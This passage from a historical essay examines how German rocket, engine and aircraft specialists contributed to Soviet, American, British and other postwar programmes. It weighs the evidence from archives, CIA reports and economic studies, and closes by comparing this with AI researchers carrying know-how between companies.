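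Many people in the West assumed that Germans were responsible. One senior official at NATO's European headquarters reportedly exclaimed, "We captured the wrong Germans." The East German press called it an insult to the Russians to suggest that Germans had played any part.

Willy Ley, a German-born writer on rocketry who knew von Braun, wrote in 1968 that the Germans had not built anything for the Russians, supervised the launches or introduced innovations. Chertok wrote in the 1990s that the R-7 had no German "birth marks". But in 1997 Olaf Przybilski, a historian at the Technical University of Dresden, pointed out that Gröttrup's group had proposed cone-shaped missiles and that both the R-7 and the N1, the rocket Korolev later designed for a Moon landing, had conical parts.

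The resemblance is real, but it is not enough to show copying. The R-7 had a central rocket with four tapering boosters around it, and all five fired at launch. The G-4 was a single rocket with one engine. Engineers working on the same problem can arrive at the same shape independently, as Jones and Busemann did with the swept wing, but Korolev's institute had the German drawings. Someone would have to check the Soviet design papers to find out whether anyone used the drawings.

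In the 2000s Irina Suslina, a Russian aerodynamicist, worked through the island's archive, which held extensive records of what the Germans did there. The editor of Albring's memoir *Gorodomlya Island* thinks her findings add to what is known about the German contribution to Soviet missiles. But an archive on the island is much better evidence of what the Germans proposed than of what Korolev's designers did with the proposals.

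Werner Albring, the group's leading aerodynamicist, was more modest. He believed that the rocket that launched Sputnik was a genuine Soviet development, and said only that the Germans had "supported and helped" the Russians. He wrote the memoir in East Germany, where the official line might have made him cautious. But by the time it came out in 1991, he no longer had to worry about censors and could have claimed more, though he apparently did not want to.

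The other witnesses are harder to trust. Chertok was a friend of Korolev's and spent his career in Soviet rocketry, so he had reason to defend the originality of the R-7. His memoirs first appeared between 1994 and 1999, according to Siddiqi in *The Chertok Memoirs*, about half a century after he worked with the Germans. But he had also recruited Gröttrup and set up RABE, and he credits the Germans with warnings he had ignored. His account of Thuringia and Kapustin Yar is therefore more convincing than his flat denial about the R-7. Ley wrote while Soviet records were closed, and his claim was too sweeping, since a filter that corrected a missile's aim was an innovation of a sort. Przybilski had some connection to the group because he taught at the university where Albring had been a professor, but that is little reason to dismiss his comparison.

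Smithsonian magazine takes the middle position that ideas from Gorodomlya influenced Soviet designers and sped up their work. This is plausible for the G-4, if only because Korolev could compare it with his own plans for the same range. But the article does not name any decision about the R-7 that the German work changed. Siddiqi's view is easier to support because he places most of the German contribution in 1945 and 1946, and many records from those years show Germans and Russians solving problems together.

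### Not needed, or shut out?

The Germans on the island might have had little effect because Soviet engineers no longer needed them, or because the authorities gave them no chance. The authorities seem to have meant to isolate them from the start. Ustinov created the island branch before the Germans had left home, so he can't have been reacting to poor work. Soviet reviewers mostly liked the G-1 and the G-4, and nobody is known to have rejected either design as unworkable. At Khimki, Glushko's bureau took its Germans off work on an improved V-2 engine and gave them jobs such as designing foundations for industrial buildings.

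Still, Ustinov could exclude the Germans only because Korolev and Glushko were making progress. He wanted long-range missiles badly enough to travel to the island twice in 1949, and on the first trip he had to wait several days for the ice to clear. If Korolev's group had been stuck, he could have brought Gröttrup back to Moscow, just as officials had let two Germans fly to Kapustin Yar when the second V-2 went off course.

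The view that Soviet rocket engineers needed German help only briefly fits the structure and engines of ballistic missiles better than it fits guidance, where Pilyugin had expected the most trouble. Hoch's group of guidance specialists moved to Moscow to work on anti-aircraft missiles more than four years after the deportation. When most of the remaining Germans went home in 1953, the authorities kept back a few more, mainly guidance experts, and eventually transferred them to Moscow too.

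Having few German experts may even have helped the Soviet engineers. A Fourmilab review of Chertok's first volume argues that the "slim pickings" in Thuringia forced the Russians to take German technology apart themselves and train their own people. This is plausible, because if they had recruited von Braun, they might have left the difficult problems to him. But they could equally have finished the R-1 sooner with his help.

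We also can't tell what Gröttrup's group would have achieved with a factory and a launch site, because it never had either. The German aircraft-engine specialists whom the Soviet Union sent to Kuibyshev, on the Volga, did have a factory and could build and test the engines they designed.

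## What German specialists achieved with and without industry around them

The Soviet authorities seized the engine specialists on the same night as the rocket designers, but put the engine specialists in a factory. By the time the last of them left, in late 1953, they had helped develop the NK-12, a turboprop (a gas-turbine engine that turns a propeller) of about 12,000 horsepower. It powered the Tu-95 bomber, and Sobolev and Khazanov write in *Creation of the TV-2 (NK-12) Turboprop Engine* that no other engine had yet matched its power.

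Helmut Gröttrup's isolated rocket group did less well than the other group. This contrast is the best reason to think that specialists depend on the industry around them. If skilled people could carry a capability anywhere, the two groups should have done about equally well.

The Soviet engine industry had much more skill in manufacturing engines than in developing them. According to *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure* (Harrison, 2003), five Soviet factories were making more than 15,000 piston engines a year by 1936–38, but they adapted foreign designs and had never learned to develop a conventional engine on their own. The Junkers and BMW engineers, by contrast, had spent their careers developing engines.

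Much of what we know about daily work at the factory comes from Germans who talked to American intelligence after they went home. Their accounts contain a lot of rumour, and the CIA circulated some of them as "unevaluated information". Sobolev and Khazanov quote Soviet ministry and factory reports, which are more reliable for test results. But the Germans described things a ministry had little reason to write down.

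### A factory in numbered boxes

Plant No. 2 was in a settlement on the Volga, about 30 km from Kuibyshev. Sobolev and Khazanov, in *German Specialists in the USSR*, count 662 Germans there. A. Scheibe led 350 of them, mostly from Junkers, and Karl Prestel led 251, mostly from BMW. The other 61 were instrument engineers.

Their equipment followed in more than 1,000 railway wagons. A returnee quoted in the CIA's *Soviet-German Research and Development Activities at Zavod No 2* (1952) said German workers had stripped the Junkers plants at Dessau down to the masonry, taking even the gas pipes and wiring. They lined the boxes with tar paper and numbered them so that someone with little experience could reassemble the parts correctly. Nearly everything reached Kuibyshev in excellent condition, unlike much of the rocket institute's equipment. The only rusty parts were in boxes that nobody opened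 until 1951.

Sobolev and Khazanov write that the buildings were ready when the Germans arrived, but the returnee remembered a deserted shell. According to the CIA's *Plant No. 2 in Upravlencheski-Gorodok*, there were no serviceable machines in November 1946. The engineers began by mending windows. Then about 40 men used crowbars and shovels to level frozen ground for the test stands, which hold an engine still while it runs so that engineers can take measurements. Soviet prisoners, mostly women, put up the buildings, and two stands were working by the spring of 1947.

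### Copies, and an engine that came too late

Soviet factories were already copying two German turbojets, the Jumo 004 as the RD-10 and the BMW 003 as the RD-20. Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian who had been technical director of the Junkers engine plant in Dessau, had helped with the Jumo 004. In May 1945 he agreed to work with the Russians and gave them all the technical documents he had. He hoped they would let him go home to Vienna after questioning him, but the interior ministry sent him to a camp near Moscow. In the spring of 1946 the government was looking for skilled workers among its prisoners and moved him to Ufa, where a factory under the engine designer V. Ya. Klimov was starting to mass-produce the Jumo 004.

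Sobolev and Khazanov say that Brandner's experience was very useful in Ufa. If so, he still had something to offer after the Russians had taken his papers and interrogated him. But any good engineer would have been useful to a factory that was short of them.

At Plant No. 2, Prestel's group spent most of 1947 trying to get more thrust out of the BMW 003. The engineers knew the engine well, but their main obstacle was the metal for its turbine blades. The Germans had made the blades from an alloy called Tinidur, which the group could not supply, and the Soviet substitute did not last as long. The engine could run for 100 hours at its normal thrust, but no more than 25 at the higher thrust before the blades developed problems. The ministry passed the project to a factory in Kazan, which improved the combustion chamber, turbine and tailpipe and raised the limit at the higher thrust to 50 hours.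 This version went into production for the MiG-9 fighter.

The Junkers group worked on a larger turbojet, the Jumo 012, which it had begun in Germany. Brandner proposed a new combustion chamber that combined the Junkers and BMW designs. The engineers also reduced the compression to put less strain on the engine, but they lacked the precision instruments to study its vibrations properly. In June 1948 a bearing failed after 28 hours of an endurance test. The engine ran for another 25 hours in July, and then inspectors found cracks in the blades. Engines had to pass a 100-hour state test before the air force would accept them. The Jumo 012 was put through this test at the end of the year, but a turbine blade broke in the 94th hour.

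The fault was probably curable. But Klimov had put the British Nene into Soviet production that year, and it gave practically the same thrust as the German engine, which weighed one and a half times as much. The ministry therefore stopped work on the 012. Several returnees instead told the CIA that the engine had passed its test and gone to Kazan or Leningrad for mass production. None of them seems to have seen this happen, and the ministry's records are much better evidence. Their mistake suggests that the Germans heard little about an engine once it had left the plant.

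### The Jumo 022

In December 1946 a deputy aviation minister, M. M. Lukin, asked the plant for a turboprop. A turboprop's propeller moves a large amount of air fairly slowly, which takes less fuel than pushing a small amount out very fast, as a turbojet does. Soviet researchers calculated that turboprops would let a bomber with a top speed of 750–800 km/h fly 2,000–2,500 km further than piston engines or turbojets would. Both German groups began designing turboprops, the Junkers group the 022 and the BMW group the 028.

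There were not enough test stands for two engines, so in 1948 the plant merged the groups and kept the 022. The director, N. M. Olekhnovich, complained that the groups had not shared their experience and blamed lingering "bourgeois competition". Scheibe became chief designer of the merged bureau. Under him, Brandner ran the design group and Prestel ran the testing.

The Soviet engineers who joined the Germans were mostly young. In 1947 the Kuibyshev Aviation Institute sent the plant its entire graduating class in engines. Brandner remembered them as curious and hard-working, with excellent training in theory but no practical experience.

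The CIA's *Turbojet and Turboprop Development Project at Zavod No. 2, Kuybyshev* (1953) describes what practical experience involved. The 022's compressor had 14 rings of blades, each shaped like a small wing. A machine milled each moving blade to shape by following a pattern, but a worker finished the front and back edges with a file and emery paper, which took a few minutes and was quicker than machining them. The plant left the finished blades unpolished because polishing had not improved the engine's performance. A British investigator might have left such details out of a report, though each would have taken only a line.

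With a factory, the engineers could find out what was wrong with their design. After a performance test, mechanics took the engine apart and laid the compressor, combustion chamber, turbine and gears on separate tables. The engineers responsible for each part inspected it while it was still dirty, then again after it had been cleaned and measured, and wrote a report. They found cracked blades, holes in the combustion chamber linings and turbine bearings that had seized. The gears caused as much trouble as anything else. The plant had built 22 of these engines by the end of 1949, according to the 1952 returnee, so the engineers could change a part and try again.

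The returnees disagree about when the 022 passed its state test. One said that it failed in the spring of 1949, when the propeller flew off, and passed that autumn. Another remembered a 100-hour test in the spring of 1950 that ended after 32 hours because the gears broke. Sobolev and Khazanov say it passed in 1950, and the CIA's *German Engineers in the USSR* (1951) describes the engine as ready for mass production that September. The Soviet Union called it the TV-2. In 1951 two TV-2s replaced the outer piston engines on a Tu-4 bomber and flew for more than 70 hours.

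The Germans went on improving the engine. When it first ran, it burned about 320 grams of fuel per horsepower-hour, according to the CIA's *Development of Soviet Aircraft Engines at Kuybyshev and Kimry-Savelovo* (1955). By the spring of 1951 the best engines burned 242, about a quarter less. One change was a graphite ring around the turbine. Hot gas that slips between the blade tips and the casing does no useful work, and graphite is soft enough for the blades to rub against, so the gap could be very small. When the graphite was damaged, fuel consumption immediately rose again.

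### Why 12,000 horsepower was hard

The Tu-95 needed engines more than twice as powerful as the TV-2. Part of the difficulty is that a gas turbine uses most of its power to drive its own compressor:

power for the propeller = power from the turbine − power taken by the compressor

If the turbine produces 36,000 horsepower and the compressor takes 24,000, 12,000 is left for the propeller. If gas then leaks past the blades and reduces the turbine's power by just 2 per cent, the propeller loses 720 horsepower, or 6 per cent of its power. A slightly inefficient compressor has a similar effect. An engine can get more from its fuel by compressing the air more and running hotter, but the turbine blades then have to withstand the heat while spinning at several thousand revolutions a minute.

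The propeller causes a separate problem, because it has to turn far more slowly than the turbine. The propellers for the first version of the bomber were 5.8 metres across. If they had turned at the turbine's speed, 7,500 revolutions a minute or 125 a second, the tips would have moved at:

π × 5.8 metres × 125 per second ≈ 2,280 metres per second

That is nearly seven times the speed of sound. A gearbox therefore kept the propellers to about 700 revolutions a minute, with their tips moving at about 214 metres per second. Power is turning force multiplied by speed, so passing on the same power at less than a tenth of the speed takes more than ten times the turning force. The gear teeth had to bear that force for hundreds of hours and still be light enough to fly. Each engine also drove two propellers on the same axis, turning in opposite directions, so that it could use all this power without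 longer blades and faster tips.

### The gearbox

The quickest solution was to put two TV-2s side by side and connect them to one gearbox. Andrei Tupolev, the bomber's designer, accepted the double engine as a temporary measure. The Soviet authorities had promised the Germans they could go home after the turboprop passed its tests, but in 1950 they let 241 of the engine specialists go and gave the rest this new task.

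The engine first ran on 7 November 1951, in front of many Soviet dignitaries, and reached only 6,500 revolutions a minute instead of the hoped-for 7,500. The CIA's *Engine Production Problems and Accomplishments at Zavod 2, Kuybyshev* (1954) contains an account by a man who had worked on tools for making blades. He said that in March 1952 the German gear designers warned that the gears would not withstand the load and recommended a redesign. The Soviet side refused. The gears kept failing on the test stand, and Soviet engineers tried polishing them and changing the teeth.

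This account is second-hand, and the informant did not know the details of the dispute. But Soviet test reports confirm that the gears were too weak. In January 1953 a gear tooth broke after 50 hours of the state test, and in April another engine failed after 21 hours. The Tu-95 had been flying with these engines since November 1952, and the flights continued. On 11 May 1953 a gearbox broke in the air. The aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing the test pilot, A. D. Perelet, and three of his crew.

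Sobolev and Khazanov wonder whether the Germans deliberately kept quiet about the failure of Heinkel's wartime bomber, whose paired engines overheated and vibrated badly. If the CIA's informant was right, some of the Germans did speak up about the gears, and nobody acted on their advice. We can't tell whether their redesign would have worked, or how long it would have taken. But an organisation that employs people with the right know-how doesn't benefit from it when it overrules them.

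### Kuznetsov's engine

After early tests showed that the double engine was inadequate, German and Soviet engineers began designing a single large one in 1951. They gave it five turbine stages instead of three and nearly doubled the compression. Gas entered the turbine at about 980 °C, around 200 degrees hotter than in the TV-2. The engine could withstand this heat because it had hollow, cooled blades and a better alloy, Nimonic. Among the Germans, Bockermann worked on the new gearbox with Russian specialists, and Enderlein worked on the propeller.

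The team tested combustion chambers, gearboxes and propeller blades separately, more than 100 times, before it assembled an engine. The plant built a huge new test bench and special rigs for the gearbox and the propeller controls. The first complete engine was ready in early 1953. It produced nearly the same power as the double engine but weighed 2,900 kg instead of 3,780 kg.

By then the director was Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose initials the engine later took. He had worked on the Jumo 004 in Ufa with Klimov and Brandner and had visited Germany to study its jet engines before taking over Plant No. 2 in 1949. Brandner wrote that the Germans liked him immediately. After the last of them left in late 1953, Kuznetsov's Soviet team finished testing the engine and improved it. The returnees in the 1955 CIA report said that the engine had not yet reached its target of 170 grams of fuel per horsepower-hour,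 while Sobolev and Khazanov list 160. The Soviet team may have lowered the fuel consumption on its own, unless the two figures refer to different flying conditions.

The Germans probably did most of the early design work. In the CIA's *Installation Description* (1952), a specialist who left in September 1950 remembered 15 to 20 Germans and three or four Soviet engineers in the design office's turbine department, and eight Germans and two Soviet engineers working on combustion chambers. The Soviet share must have grown after that, since 241 Germans left in 1950 while the Soviet graduates were gaining experience. By 1953 some of those graduates had worked beside the Germans for six years, about four times as long as the Soviet rocket engineers had in Thuringia.

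The plant also relied on factories elsewhere, since no group of engine designers could have made all the parts itself. A Moscow factory supplied the propellers and their controls, the oil pump came from Omsk, and ignition parts came from Sverdlovsk. In the first half of 1949 the engineers could run only limited tests on the 022 because the propeller, gearbox and governor were not ready.

### The factory and the island

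The engine designers could build what they designed, unlike Gröttrup's group on the island of Gorodomlya. They also got useful information, including Soviet test reports on the Nene, which they used to try to reduce the 012's fuel consumption.

Plant No. 2 was a tense place to work, however. Guards stood in watchtowers, some of the Germans informed on their colleagues, and only Soviet staff could work in the secret archive. One specialist who applied for a pass to a new test stand had to wait until an unrelated state test was over. Managers were quick to suspect sabotage, and a German engineer, Kümmel, summed up his years there as "Every change means a reprimand." Compulsion and suspicion evidently did not stop good engineers from building a good engine, so these conditions can't fully explain why the rocket group achieved less.

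The instrument engineers at Plant No. 2 did work closer to the rocket group's. They developed an autopilot, and in 1949 the ministry gave them an American B-25 bomber to test it in. The plant's director reported that the autopilot performed excellently. They also made control equipment for a cruise missile and had the first batch ready by autumn 1947. In September 1950 the authorities transferred 43 of them to the armaments ministry to join the German rocket engineers.

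But the engine designers got factories and test aircraft because the aviation ministry wanted a large turboprop and was counting on them to develop it. Kuznetsov's reputation depended on the engine the Germans were designing, whereas Korolev was Gröttrup's rival. The authorities also promised the engine specialists that success would get them home, but kept that promise only in part. The comparison supports the view that specialists need industry around them, but part of the difference in what the two groups achieved comes from how much each ministry still needed its Germans.

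### Baade's bombers

The largest group of German aircraft designers had plenty of industry around it but contributed very little to the Soviet air force. Brunolf Baade, formerly of Junkers, led 332 specialists at Plant No. 1 in Podberezye, about 100 km north of Moscow. Another 187 worked there in a separate bureau on an experimental rocket aircraft. By early 1947 the plant also employed about 1,500 Soviet workers and engineers. The Germans did most of the design work, while the Soviet staff worked mainly in production. A government decree had also ordered the expansion of an airfield for testing the Germans' aircraft.

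Baade's group designed two jet bombers in the Soviet Union, the EF-140 and the swept-wing "150". Both flew, but neither went into production. Soviet aircraft designers depended much less on foreign help than engine designers did, and Ilyushin's design bureau was flying its own successful jet bomber, the Il-28, by 1948. According to the CIA's *Aircraft Development Activities at Pilot Plant No. 1 in Podberezye*, the plant switched to helicopter parts in late 1951, when the Germans' work was nearly over, and began making prams shortly before they left.

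Baade's group is the strongest evidence that a factory was not enough. The group had a factory and flew its aircraft, but the Soviet Union had little need for its bombers because Soviet designers could supply their own. The engine specialists had the advantage of expertise that the Soviets lacked.

### Kurt Tank in Argentina and India

Kurt Tank, who had designed the Fw 190 fighter for the German firm Focke-Wulf, went to work in countries with much less industry. He moved to Argentina in 1947 with a group of colleagues, and their swept-wing jet fighter, the Pulqui II, first flew in June 1950. Argentina had no jet engine of its own, so the aircraft used a British Nene. But Argentina built only prototypes, some of which crashed. The government was also running short of money, and the project lost its main sponsor when the armed forces overthrew President Juan Perón in 1955.

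Tank then moved to India, where he and a small German team designed the HF-24 Marut with the engineers of Hindustan Aircraft in Bangalore. It first flew in June 1961. The company built nearly 150, which served in the Indian Air Force for more than 20 years. Tank had intended the Marut to fly at about twice the speed of sound, using a more powerful version of a British engine, the Orpheus. The Indian government would not pay to develop that version, and the search for another engine failed. The Marut flew with an ordinary Orpheus and could barely reach the speed of sound.

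India could build Tank's aircraft, but it had no industry that could develop a jet engine, and as an aircraft designer Tank could not make up for that. But more money might have solved the problem, since the British manufacturer could probably have developed the engine if paid to. In Argentina the engine was available, but money and political support ran out.

Tank had a working fighter within about three years of reaching Argentina, although neither Argentina nor India had designed a jet of this kind before. This is good evidence that specialists can design and build a prototype almost anywhere if they can buy the parts they can't make. Production also needs suppliers, steady money and a customer who still wants the result, and nearly every project that stopped early lacked one of these. That doesn't prove the specialists were skilled enough, though. Most prototypes never reach production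 even in countries with strong industries, so some of Tank's and Baade's aircraft might have failed even with a strong industry around them.

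## How far the receiving countries would have got without the specialists

Any estimate of how much time von Braun's group saved the United States is partly a guess, because it depends on when other American engineers would have flown a similar missile without the group. The group first flew the Redstone missile in 1953, so it saved three years if the others would have needed until 1956, but only one if they could have done it by 1954.

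Comparing the receiving countries is a limited way to measure what the specialists contributed, because people, papers and hardware usually arrived together. The US Army had also picked many of the ablest engineers and had the richest government behind it, so any of these advantages might explain a good American missile. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had German help too, so none of the four shows how far a country would have got without it.

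Saving time on a rocket also may not make the finished weapon available any sooner. Suppose German specialists helped a country finish a long-range rocket in 1952 instead of 1955, but the country's nuclear warhead was too heavy for the rocket until 1955. The country would have a usable nuclear missile in 1955 with or without their help.

### Four countries and their missiles

The table compares when each country launched a V-2, flew a copy or successor, and had a long-range ballistic missile, defined here as one with a range of at least 2,500 km.

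| Country | First V-2 launch | First copy or successor | First long-range missile of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2 October 1945 | None | Blue Streak, begun in 1955, never in service |
| United States | 16 April 1946 | Redstone, first flown in 1953 | Atlas, first flown in 1957 |
| Soviet Union | 18 October 1947 | R-1, first flown in 1948 | R-7, first flown in 1957 |
| France | None | Véronique, a research rocket of the early 1950s | S2, in service from 1971 |

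Britain was the first of the receiving countries to launch a V-2 but never had a long-range missile of its own in service, so an early launch was evidently no guide to later progress. The number of specialists was no guide either. France hired almost as many people from Peenemünde as the US Army did in its first round, but France's long-range missile came more than a decade after the American one. The Soviet Union had fewer of Peenemünde's senior engineers than the United States and had sent most of its German rocket specialists home by 1953, yet the two countries flew intercontinental missiles in the same year.

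So German specialists were not enough to give a country a long-range missile. The table doesn't show whether a country could have built one without them, or how much longer that would have taken. The dates also depend on what each government wanted and could afford. The Soviet Union copied the V-2 within a year of first launching one because its leaders had ordered a copy. The United States never ordered a copy, so the five years between the R-1 and the Redstone don't measure a difference in skill.

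### Operation Backfire

Britain's early launch came from Operation Backfire, which *‘The Other End of a Trajectory’* (Hall, 2019) treats as the start of a serious attempt to build missiles. On 15 May 1945 General Eisenhower, the Allied commander in western Europe, proposed firing about 30 captured V-2s. He argued that a trial would save many years of development work and ensure the Germans withheld nothing. He also warned that launching was so intricate that the German technicians would soon lose their skill unless they were made to demonstrate it.

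The trial took place near Cuxhaven, on the North Sea coast. By the end of August the British commander, Major-General Alexander Cameron, had more than 600 Germans working for him. Only 79 were technicians, while 120 were military mechanics and 414 were unskilled prisoners of war. Many of the rocket parts came from ditches and railway sidings, and the team launched only three rockets. The first flew perfectly on 2 October, and the second crashed into the sea two days later. The third flew fairly well on 15 October in front of foreign observers and the press.

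The Americans had lent the British 85 captured rocket experts for the Backfire trial, and in August Colonel Toftoy asked for 27 of them back. The British agreed to return 15 but said the trial could not succeed without the other 12. The Americans answered that Backfire was only about assembling and launching rockets, so other Germans could easily replace them. The British kept the 12 until the launches were over. They evidently thought these men were hard to replace, although a commander with a deadline would probably have said the same about any experienced staff.

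Backfire produced an unusually good written record. Dieter Huzel, one of the German engineers, called the British reports "more comprehensive than anything that existed in German files". Cameron believed everything was now known and others only had to use it. The *Daily Mail* claimed Britain could do without German help within three weeks if it wished.

British officials still wanted to hire the Germans, but handled it badly. They told the engineers nothing about future jobs until March 1946, then offered contracts that did not specify the work or what would happen to their families. The engineers refused, and most accepted French offers instead. Only ten came to Britain that November, to a new rocket establishment at Westcott in Buckinghamshire. They included Walter Riedel, who had run the design office at Peenemünde, and Johannes Schmidt, who had worked on submarines during the war and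 posed as a rocket expert to get a job. A year later, an explosion at Westcott killed Schmidt and two British colleagues.

Britain had excellent reports but had lost most of the German specialists. Its failure to produce a long-range missile is weak evidence that documents are not enough, because it hardly tried to build one. In early 1947 the armed forces wanted a rocket with a range of up to 2,000 miles, but that autumn the committee on guided weapons recommended bombers instead, and in 1948 the Ministry of Supply cut back the research because of the cost. A shortage of Germans is also a poor explanation for the lack of a missile, since by 1949 Britain employed 90 German scientists, about a third of whom worked directly on guided weapons.

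Hall thinks Backfire was worthwhile partly because it showed that a V-2 could not carry an atomic bomb. The rocket could lift 2,150 pounds, and the bombs of the time weighed at least 9,000. The finding helped Britain decide to spend its money on jet bombers, a benefit that does not appear in a table of missiles. But anyone who knew the two weights could have reached the same conclusion without launching a rocket.

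### American missiles outside von Braun's group

The nearest thing to a control is the American missiles that other teams developed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California built the Corporal for the Army and first flew it in May 1947. Like the V-2, it was a guided missile with a liquid-fuel engine, but it had less than half the range. The laboratory had been working on rockets during the war, so the United States did have people who could build a guided missile, though they had not yet built one as large as the V-2.

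The aircraft company Convair went further with its experimental MX-774 rocket, which it flew three times in 1948. The rocket's tank walls doubled as its outer skin, and it steered by swivelling its engines, as in the designs Gröttrup's group was working on in the Soviet Union at about the same time. Convair's engineers could not have seen those designs, so people who knew the V-2 could apparently find some of the main improvements independently. The Air Force had already stopped funding the project in 1947, but Convair later applied what it had learned to the Atlas missile.

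The Navy's Polaris, which a submarine first launched from underwater in 1960, burned solid fuel. Its engines therefore owed little to the V-2.

These missiles suggest that the United States would have had long-range missiles without von Braun's group, though perhaps later, but they do not show that it could have managed without any Germans. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), the historian Michael Neufeld says that only about 20 per cent of the Paperclip specialists belonged to von Braun's group. The others worked throughout the American armed forces and industry, and von Braun's engineers also advised private contractors while they were in Texas. American engineers could also learn from the captured V-2s. Finding out how much German help each contractor had would require going through its staff lists and correspondence.

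### Estimates of the years saved

Neufeld says in the same interview that the V-2 brought forward the intercontinental missile and the space rocket "by as much as a decade". He has no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he has written at length about the V-2's failure as a weapon and the crimes behind its production. But his estimate is for the V-2 as a whole, including the example it set and everything the Allies learned from captured rockets and papers. The specialists account for only part of that decade, and he does not say how much.

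Officials in 1945 gave vaguer estimates. Major General Hugh Knerr was deputy commander for administration of the US Strategic Air Forces in Europe. According to Defense Media Network, he told his superior, General Carl Spaatz, that the Americans had been "alarmingly backward in many fields of research". He warned that they would stay several years behind unless they took both the equipment and "the brains that developed it". Like Neufeld's estimate, this doesn't separate the value of the people from that of the hardware. British ministries hoped that Backfire might save years of development work, and Eisenhower wrote of many years.

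All these were predictions by officials who were asking for something. Eisenhower wanted approval for the launches, and Knerr wanted the Air Forces to recruit Germans. Brian Crim argues in an essay for the Library of Social Science that officers overruled sceptical scientific advisers because they wanted the next breakthrough and the largest share of military spending. The Germans had an interest too. In 1948 General Dornberger, by then in the United States, urged the government to invest heavily in military research, even if the organisation this required seemed to violate American economic ideals.

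Some officials had reason to play down the need for foreigners. Sir Alwyn Crow, who ran Britain's work on guided projectiles, was asking for better facilities when he wrote in October 1945 that his technicians were "equal and superior" to those of Germany, the United States and Russia. But he admitted that the German V-weapons were far beyond anything Britain had been able to pay for.

None of these officials estimated the savings in money. The sums that Goodyear and other manufacturers reported were for reading a report, and can't be used to estimate the value of employing its author.

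British officials later judged that keeping experts away from the Soviet Union "may have delayed Russian developments" but had "hardly prevented them". This judgment is more credible than the predictions, because the officials were admitting that their own policy had achieved little. But they did not say how long any delay was.

### What economists have measured

The best measurement of a related event comes from a study of refugees from the Nazis, *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013). It covers chemists who lost their university posts after April 1933, when a new law removed Jews from the German civil service. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 had lost their jobs by 1941, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

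The economists used patents to see whether Americans became more inventive in the refugees' fields. They took 166 technology classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists held American patents. The refugees had patents in 60 of these classes and none in the other 106. The economists compared how much patenting by American inventors grew in the two groups of classes after 1933.

The comparison is necessary because patenting might have grown anyway. Suppose patents rose from 100 a year to 150 in the classes without refugees, and from 100 to 190 in the classes with them. The first increase, 50, is an estimate of what would have happened regardless, so the refugees get credit for only 40 of the 90 additional patents in their classes. In the real data, this method gave an increase of 31 per cent in the refugees' fields.

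That figure would be wrong if the refugees who reached America worked in fields with unusually good or bad prospects there. The economists therefore used the pre-1933 fields of all the dismissed chemists, wherever they later went. Those chemists had chosen their fields without knowing they would have to leave, so their choices are unlikely to reflect which fields were about to do well in America. This method gave an increase of 71 per cent.

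The economists think the 31 per cent is too low because the United States may not have got the best of the refugees or of their fields. British universities were keen to hire the most prominent, and antisemitism kept many out of good American jobs. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. But the large gap between the estimates shows how much the answer depends on the method. Both estimates are based on a few dozen people, and the effect shrank most when the economists allowed for trends that had already begun in each class.

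The growth in patenting came mainly from Americans who were new to the refugees' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. Inventors already working in those fields did not become more productive. The refugees' co-inventors became especially active after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s. Similarly, at Huntsville, many young Americans learned rocketry from the Germans and later took over.

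Skilled newcomers can also displace people. Moser and colleagues cite work by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran showing that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in the same fields came to the United States following the Cold War, possibly because journal space and funding were limited.

American science was also growing fast without the Germans. In *Inventing the Endless Frontier*, Gross and Sampat (2020) studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which spent nearly $8 billion in today's money on research contracts during the war. They compared patenting in heavily funded and lightly funded fields, in the United States and in allied countries. By 1970, in the quarter of fields with the most wartime research, American patenting was over 50 per cent higher than British or French patenting, relative to prewar levels. The gap had not been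 growing before the war.

Someone who compared American technology in 1940 and 1970 might credit the Paperclip specialists with progress that wartime spending had started. Britain and France also took in Germans, so their presence alone cannot explain why the United States pulled ahead. But the specialists may have contributed to the gap, since some worked in fields that had received wartime money, such as jet propulsion. The growth was strongest in places that were already inventive before 1940, which supports the view that what a country already knows matters a great deal.

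### Why the refugees are a poor guide to Paperclip

Applying the 31 per cent to Paperclip would be a mistake. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists compare the refugee chemists with today's academic superstars, whereas Paperclip took engineers and technicians of very mixed ability. The refugees also joined universities and companies where they could teach, publish and choose collaborators, but the Paperclip specialists began in military custody and much of their work was secret. If the refugees had their effect by attracting newcomers, the Paperclip specialists should have had a smaller effect because they could not freely meet newcomers.

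These restrictions mattered less over time. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist, joined the US Army Signal Corps under Paperclip in 1947 and left for the Sprague Electric Company in 1952. In 1959 he invented a way of isolating components on a single piece of semiconductor, which Hagmann calls a key step towards the integrated circuit. The Germans on the island of Gorodomlya were not free to change employers in this way, so the refugees are an even worse guide to the Soviet programme.

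Some recruits were valuable mainly because the laboratories were short of staff. Many American physicists left government work after the war, and the universities were not producing enough graduates to replace them. Hagmann says that Paperclip helped to fill the gap, and the Signal Corps laboratories in New Jersey took at least 50 specialists. Without the Germans, these laboratories would have missed out on a lot of good work, even if the Germans had known nothing that Americans did not.

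There seems to be no statistical study of Paperclip comparable to the one of the refugee chemists. Hagmann writes that nobody has systematically evaluated the case files. Patents would also be a poor measure of secret work, which is why Moser and colleagues left out the refugee physicists, although some of them had helped to build the atomic bomb.

A fair comparison is also harder to find for Paperclip than for the chemists. The Nazis dismissed most of the chemists for being Jewish, which had nothing to do with the prospects of their research in America. Paperclip officials chose people they expected to be useful, so those people's fields might have done well even without them. One could compare the fields of candidates who accepted an American offer with the fields of those who refused. Some refused because they wanted to rebuild research in Germany, which had little to do with how their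 subject would fare in the United States.

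## The view that AI know-how also moves with researchers

An AI company can keep its code and its model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, on closely guarded computers, but its researchers can resign and join a rival. On this view, the lesson O'Reagan drew from the Allies' trouble with German documents applies to AI too, and researchers who leave can take a company's methods with them even if no files leak.

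Some of the knowledge a researcher takes with her is plain information. Suppose the computers training a new model at her old laboratory kept failing, and her team had twenty ideas for a fix, each of which took a week to test. If only one works, a rival testing them in random order would need ten and a half weeks on average to find it, but if the rival hired her, she could identify it immediately. She could write the answer in a sentence, so it isn't tacit knowledge, but her old colleagues may never have written down which ideas failed.

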